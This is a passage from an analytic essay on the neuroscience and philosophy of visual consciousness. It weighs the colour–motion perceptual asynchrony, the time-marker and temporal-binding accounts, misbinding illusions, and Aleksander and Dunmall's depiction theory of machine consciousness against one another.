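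Locking has since become less prominent. In *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, Aleksander and Morton held that a machine's states become subjective through iconic learning and muscular indexing. Their 2019 paper instead bases subjectivity on the machine's ability to hold and use states after the input has gone, and mentions the five requirements only in passing. It also extends the approach to the feeling of understanding a word, which they identify with a network settling into a stable state instead of wandering at random. The paper treats movement as something the machine learns to do, and its definition of a subjective state includes no signal about eye or head position.

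## Where the positions part: timing, binding and sufficiency

We can't learn when a person sees blue from a machine that pictures a blue banana. Zeki and Bartels' account of the timing depends on interpreting the lag of about 80 ms between colour and motion as a delay in experience. But people could give the same answers in the experiments if they became conscious of colour and motion at the same moment and misjudged which colour went with which motion.

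### Does the lag show when people see colour and motion?

In 2002 the vision researchers Nishida and Johnston proposed that a misjudgement of this kind occurs. On their account, the brain picks out salient changes in colour and in motion, which they call time markers, and matches these markers with one another rather than comparing the times at which it finishes processing the colour and the motion.

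A square that turns from red to green changes colour in a single step, but one that stops rising and starts to fall was already changing position, and only its direction is new. Nishida and Johnston argue that such turning points are hard to detect in a rapid display, so the brain tends to match the colour change with the movement itself. In the simplest version of this idea, the brain's time marker for an upward movement lasting 250 ms would fall at the midpoint, 125 ms after the square reversed. A colour change at that moment would seem to coincide with the start of the movement, even though the motion signal was not delayed.

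Nishida and Johnston had three main pieces of evidence. First, asynchronies of up to 100 ms did not show up in reaction times, according to *Probing perceptual asynchrony*, a summary of the experiments. If people see colour 80 ms earlier than motion, they should respond sooner to a change of colour than to a change of direction. Second, when people judged which change came first, the asynchrony disappeared in slow displays. Third, Nishida and Johnston swapped the roles of the two attributes, so that an object jumped between two positions while its colour changed gradually from red to green and back. Colour now had the turning points, and it seemed late.

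Moutoussis replies that reaction times include the time needed to decide and move, and that motion might trigger a response before the person is conscious of it. One earlier study found faster responses to colour. He still regards Nishida and Johnston's result as an open question for his view. He objects that people in the swapped experiment were pairing a position with a drift in colour, which is a different task from pairing two colours with two motions.

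His reply about slow displays is weaker. He argues that 80 ms is too small a share of a long cycle to matter, but an 80 ms gap between two events is the same length however long the cycle is, and people judging which came first should notice it.

The time-marker account also has difficulties. On the simple version above, the lag should grow with the length of each movement. Using Chuard's cycle lengths, it would be about 177 ms in Moutoussis and Zeki's slower display and 141 ms in their faster one, but they measured 78 and 84 ms. In *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, people also perceived a pattern that alternated between up and right earlier than one that alternated between up and down. Both patterns had turning points, so a mismatch between different kinds of marker can't explain the difference.

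Clifford, Arnold and Pearson (2003), in *A paradox of temporal perception revealed by a stimulus oscillating in colour*, found that when colour and orientation each changed in a single step, people could generally judge whether the changes were simultaneous to within 10 ms. When the same people reported which colour went with which orientation, their answers indicated a lead for colour of up to 50 ms. This is the most puzzling result for both sides, because a fixed delay in experience should affect both judgements and a mismatch of markers should affect neither.

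Clifford and colleagues suggest that pairing depends on how the cells' responses unfold over time. Suppose the response to a colour reaches full strength at once, while the response to a motion starts at the same moment but takes 160 ms to build up and 160 ms to die away. Someone judging which change came first could rely on when the responses start and notice no difference. Pairing colours with motions would instead rely on the whole response, and a steady build-up over 160 ms has the same average effect as a delay of 80 ms. On this explanation, the lag reflects a real difference in processing, but motion need not become conscious at one particular moment.

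Researchers still dispute whether the effect is reliable. Huang, Su and Zhou (2023), in *Revisiting the color-motion asynchrony*, attribute the doubt to contradictory findings and flawed methods. One problem is which feature participants are asked to report, since asking for the colour during upward motion may direct attention differently from asking for the motion during red. Moutoussis describes one brief report in which the lag reversed when the question was reversed, and a later study that tested many more offsets and found that the question made no significant difference.

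### Can people misjudge the order of their own experiences?

In *Time and the observer* (1992), the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne raise a deeper objection. They reject what they call the Cartesian Theater, a place in the brain where everything comes together and the order of arrival fixes the order in which things seem to happen. They argue that the brain makes many judgements in different places and keeps revising them, and that the apparent order of events is one of its interpretations.

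In one of their examples, a red spot flashes briefly, followed by a green spot a short distance away. People see a single spot move across and change colour on the way. They seem to see green before the second spot appears, although the brain could not yet have had any information about its colour. If the apparent order can differ from the order of events in the brain, a report that red accompanied upward motion does not show when either experience occurred.

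Moutoussis's best evidence against a late misjudgement is a 2001 experiment by Arnold and colleagues. If someone watches a red pattern rotate to the right and a green one rotate to the left for long enough, a stationary red pattern afterwards seems to rotate to the left. The after-effect therefore shows which colours and motions the visual system has linked, without anyone reporting a pairing. If the brain pairs colours and directions correctly, there should be no after-effect when each colour is shown equally long with each direction. Arnold and colleagues instead found after-effects that fitted the lag.

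Response bias could not easily produce this result, which suggests that the mispairing arises in visual processing. The result is weaker evidence about consciousness, because cells can adapt to a combination of colour and motion whether or not the person is aware of it. Moutoussis himself treats the after-effect as a sign of implicit processing.

He admits that his interpretation assumes both that there is an objective time at which a percept arises and that people perceive each experience as happening when it occurs. He finds the alternatives even vaguer, and asks how a timing mechanism could have simultaneous access to systems that never meet in one place. That is a fair question for Nishida and Johnston, but it is no objection to Dennett and Kinsbourne, who deny that the brain needs such a place.

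Recordings could help decide between delayed processing and time markers. If each person's lag matched the difference in how quickly their colour and motion responses built up, and the two changed together when the display changed, there would be little left to explain with time markers. Recordings could not settle the dispute with Dennett and Kinsbourne in the same way, because both men deny that there is a definite moment of experience to measure.

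Chuard uses the lag to argue against retentionalism, the view that someone can be conscious of the first and last notes of a ringtone in a single experience that takes almost no time. He argues that, without memory, this would require the brain to spend longer processing the first note than the last. Yet in Moutoussis and Zeki's display, each attribute seems to take about the same time to process at every repetition. An experience that covered just two stages of a rapid display would need delays of 330 to 780 ms, while standard estimates of the time needed for conscious vision run from 80 to 200 ms. If the brain waited that long, it should also be able to pair the colours and motions correctly.

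The argument works only if the lag reflects when each attribute becomes conscious. Researchers still disagree about how long visual experience lags behind the stimulus. Fleming and Michel conclude that conscious vision is slow because later events can alter what people see. In a recent reply, *Conscious vision*, de Jong objects that they treat experience as too discrete and serial.

If the lag turned out to be only a matter of judgement, Aleksander and Dunmall could keep their depiction condition and apply it to the parts of a single experience. The condition concerns what a cell's firing represents, and a cell can combine red with a place whether people see red before the motion or together with it. Such a finding would weaken Zeki and Bartels's case more, since the lag is their main reason for thinking that the experiences of colour and motion are separate in time.

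### Can a shared place bind colour to motion?

Even if people see colour and motion at the same moment, the binding problem remains. In *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, a reply to Zeki and Bartels, Engel, Fries and colleagues (1999) proposed that synchronised firing solves it. When a red ball rises and a green ball falls, the cells for red and upward would fire within milliseconds of each other. So would the cells for green and downward, but at slightly different moments from the first group. Cells at later stages of processing respond better to spikes that arrive together, so synchrony could also help select which signals reach consciousness.

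Engel and colleagues had recorded from V1 in awake cats while each eye saw a different pattern. The synchrony of the cells, rather than their average activity, correlated with which pattern the cat was following. They accept that this doesn't prove that synchrony causes perception. Some causal evidence comes from insects. Drugs that blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates made it harder for them to tell smells apart.

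They also doubt that microconsciousness is a useful idea. They think it makes sense to call a person conscious, but not one of the person's visual areas. They point out that Zeki and Bartels had no solution to their own "grand problem" of how the brain binds the microconsciousnesses. They propose synchrony as a solution.

Zeki allows that synchrony may join signals about the same attribute, such as the parts of a long line. His doubts about a central clock rest partly on the finding that the activity of different visual areas is less correlated when people watch a film than when they rest. That finding isn't strong evidence against Engel and colleagues, because two groups of cells can synchronise by exchanging signals, without a central clock, and brain scans that track blood flow over seconds can't show whether cells fire together to the millisecond.

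Zeki suggests that the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, binds events that fall within the same cycle of its rhythm, though he calls this entirely speculative. At 6 cycles per second, each cycle lasts about 167 ms, so two signals 80 ms apart would share a cycle only about half the time if they arrived at random points in it. A more basic problem is that the red and green balls are visible at the same time, so all four signals could fall within one cycle, and the rhythm would not determine which colour was rising.

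A shared place would. The two tests below analyse what this idea implies and are not taken from published criticism of Aleksander and Dunmall.

Suppose that a red ball moves to the right at 10 degrees per second, the speed of the dots in Lo and Zeki's main experiment. During a lag of 80 ms it travels

$$10\ \text{degrees per second}\times 0.08\ \text{seconds}=0.8\ \text{degrees}.$$

When activity in the colour system represents red at 5 degrees, activity in the motion system still represents movement at 4.2 degrees. This 0.8-degree difference hardly matters if the nearest other ball is 10 degrees away. But Lo and Zeki's display had 500 dots in a square 5 degrees across, so evenly spread dots would be about 0.22 degrees apart. If half the dots in such a display were red and half green, and the two colours moved in opposite directions, a position 0.8 degrees out of date could easily belong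 to a dot of the other colour.

The brain could correct for this by matching each motion with the colour that was present 80 ms earlier. It would then be matching times as well as places. If it could do this reliably, people should not mispair colours and motions in Moutoussis and Zeki's display.

The other test uses an illusion that lasts as long as people keep looking. In *Steady-state misbinding of colour and motion*, Wu, Kanai and Shimojo (2004) made people combine colours and motions wrongly while they watched a stable display. Caltech's *The Brain Can Make Errors in Reassembling the Color and Motion* describes a screen of red and green dots. In the centre, the red dots moved up and the green dots down. Even when the researchers reversed these directions at the sides, observers tended to see red moving up and green moving down across the whole screen.

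Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2014), in *Misbinding of Color and Motion in Human Visual Cortex*, tested a modified version of the illusion on 12 people, who saw the wrong pairing 80% of the time on average. Afterwards, dots of one colour seemed to drift opposite to the direction people had *perceived* for that colour, which was the reverse of its real direction. Brain scans showed adaptation to the wrong pairing in areas V1 to V5, most strongly in V2.

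This is a serious problem for the idea that a shared place is enough to bind attributes. Each dot at the side had its colour and its motion in the same place, yet people kept pairing them wrongly. A defender could answer that place signals are too coarse at the edge of vision. If every small region contains both colours and both directions, a coarse signal can't determine which colour goes with which direction, and the brain may copy the pairing from the centre. That seems plausible, but it means that something besides place determines the pairing. Depiction in the narrower sense is unaffected, since people still see the wrongly paired dots out in front of them.

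Zhang and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with Zeki's view that binding happens after perception and outside the visual brain, because the wrong pairing affected visual areas. Zhang and colleagues linked this pairing to stronger feedback from V4 and V5 to V2. The evidence for feedback is less secure than the evidence for the illusion, since it depends on comparing models of how the areas influence one another. The model with signals in both directions had a probability of 53%, compared with 41% for one with forward signals only.

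One could test the defence by spreading the dots at the sides further apart. If coarse place signals cause the illusion, it should fade once each region contains only one dot. Testing locking itself would require an eye movement. Researchers could show a colour just before the movement and a motion just after it, at the same place relative to the head but at different places on the retina. If people joined the two as readily as when the eyes stayed still, and more readily than a colour and a motion that shared only a retinal position, gaze signals would probably be contributing to binding.

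### Is activity in visual areas enough for experience?

Synchrony or a shared location would not show that the colour system can produce an experience of red by itself. On this question, Zeki and Bartels side with local theories, which hold that activity in visual areas is enough for visual experience. Kozuch's *A new low* defends a related theory, in which loops of activity within the visual cortex are necessary and sufficient for visual experience, provided that certain background conditions hold. Rival theories require higher-level processing, such as the wide broadcast of information in global workspace theory. Engel and colleagues also favour a broad view, expecting consciousness to involve memory, emotion and the preparation of movement.

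The strength of the sufficiency claim depends on what counts as a background condition. Zeki thinks it unlikely that an area cut off from the rest of the cortex could finish processing its signals, and says that nobody knows which connections it needs. If the colour system needs most of a working brain around it, calling its activity "sufficient" is a weaker claim than it first seems. It would still imply that a person could see red without first attending to it or being ready to report it.

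This makes the claim hard to test, since researchers usually rely on reports to find out what people have seen. Critics of local theories cite experiments in which an event more than 300 ms after a stimulus changes what people report seeing. A defender can say that people briefly had the original experience but could not report it. That may be correct, but it weakens reports as evidence elsewhere, including in the colour and motion experiments.

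In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, designed with supporters of both. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images such as faces and objects. Visual areas, the lower temporal lobe and part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, which is consistent with theories that locate experience there, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony there that integrated information theory predicts. The frontal cortex carried little information about some features of the images, and it mostly lacked the burst of activity that global workspace theory predicts when an image disappears.

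The results give some support to the idea that visual areas sustain visual experience, but they don't show that those areas could do so alone. A signal can contain information about a face without making anyone conscious of the face. The images were all easy to see, so the main comparison was not between seen and unseen images. The test also didn't examine whether locked cells contribute more to experience than other cells.

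After-images are evidence that gaze signals affect experience. The after-image of a bright lamp stays at the same place on the retina, but in a dark room it seems to move when the eyes move. The brain must therefore be using information about the eyes to determine where the after-image appears. This supports Aleksander and Dunmall's link between muscular signals and a world "out there", but it doesn't show that the locked cells make the after-image conscious.

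Locked activity may also occur without experience. Some people with visual form agnosia can't describe the shape or tilt of an object but can shape and turn their hand correctly to grasp it. The brain needs gaze signals to guide the hand to the right place. If these people have no experience of the shape that guides their hand, a cell can represent an element of the world and its place relative to the body without contributing to experience. Some researchers doubt that the guidance is entirely unconscious, and suspect that these patients have a degraded experience they are reluctant to report.

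If the guidance is unconscious, locking is not sufficient for experience, even in a living brain, though it could still be necessary. Researchers could test this in patients with Riddoch syndrome, who see fast motion despite damage to V1, by asking them to point to the motion with their eyes turned in different directions. Accurate pointing alone would prove little, because the brain might guide the hand unconsciously. But if a patient clearly saw the motion as out in the world and V5's responses to it no longer depended on gaze, locking in V5 could not be necessary for that experience.
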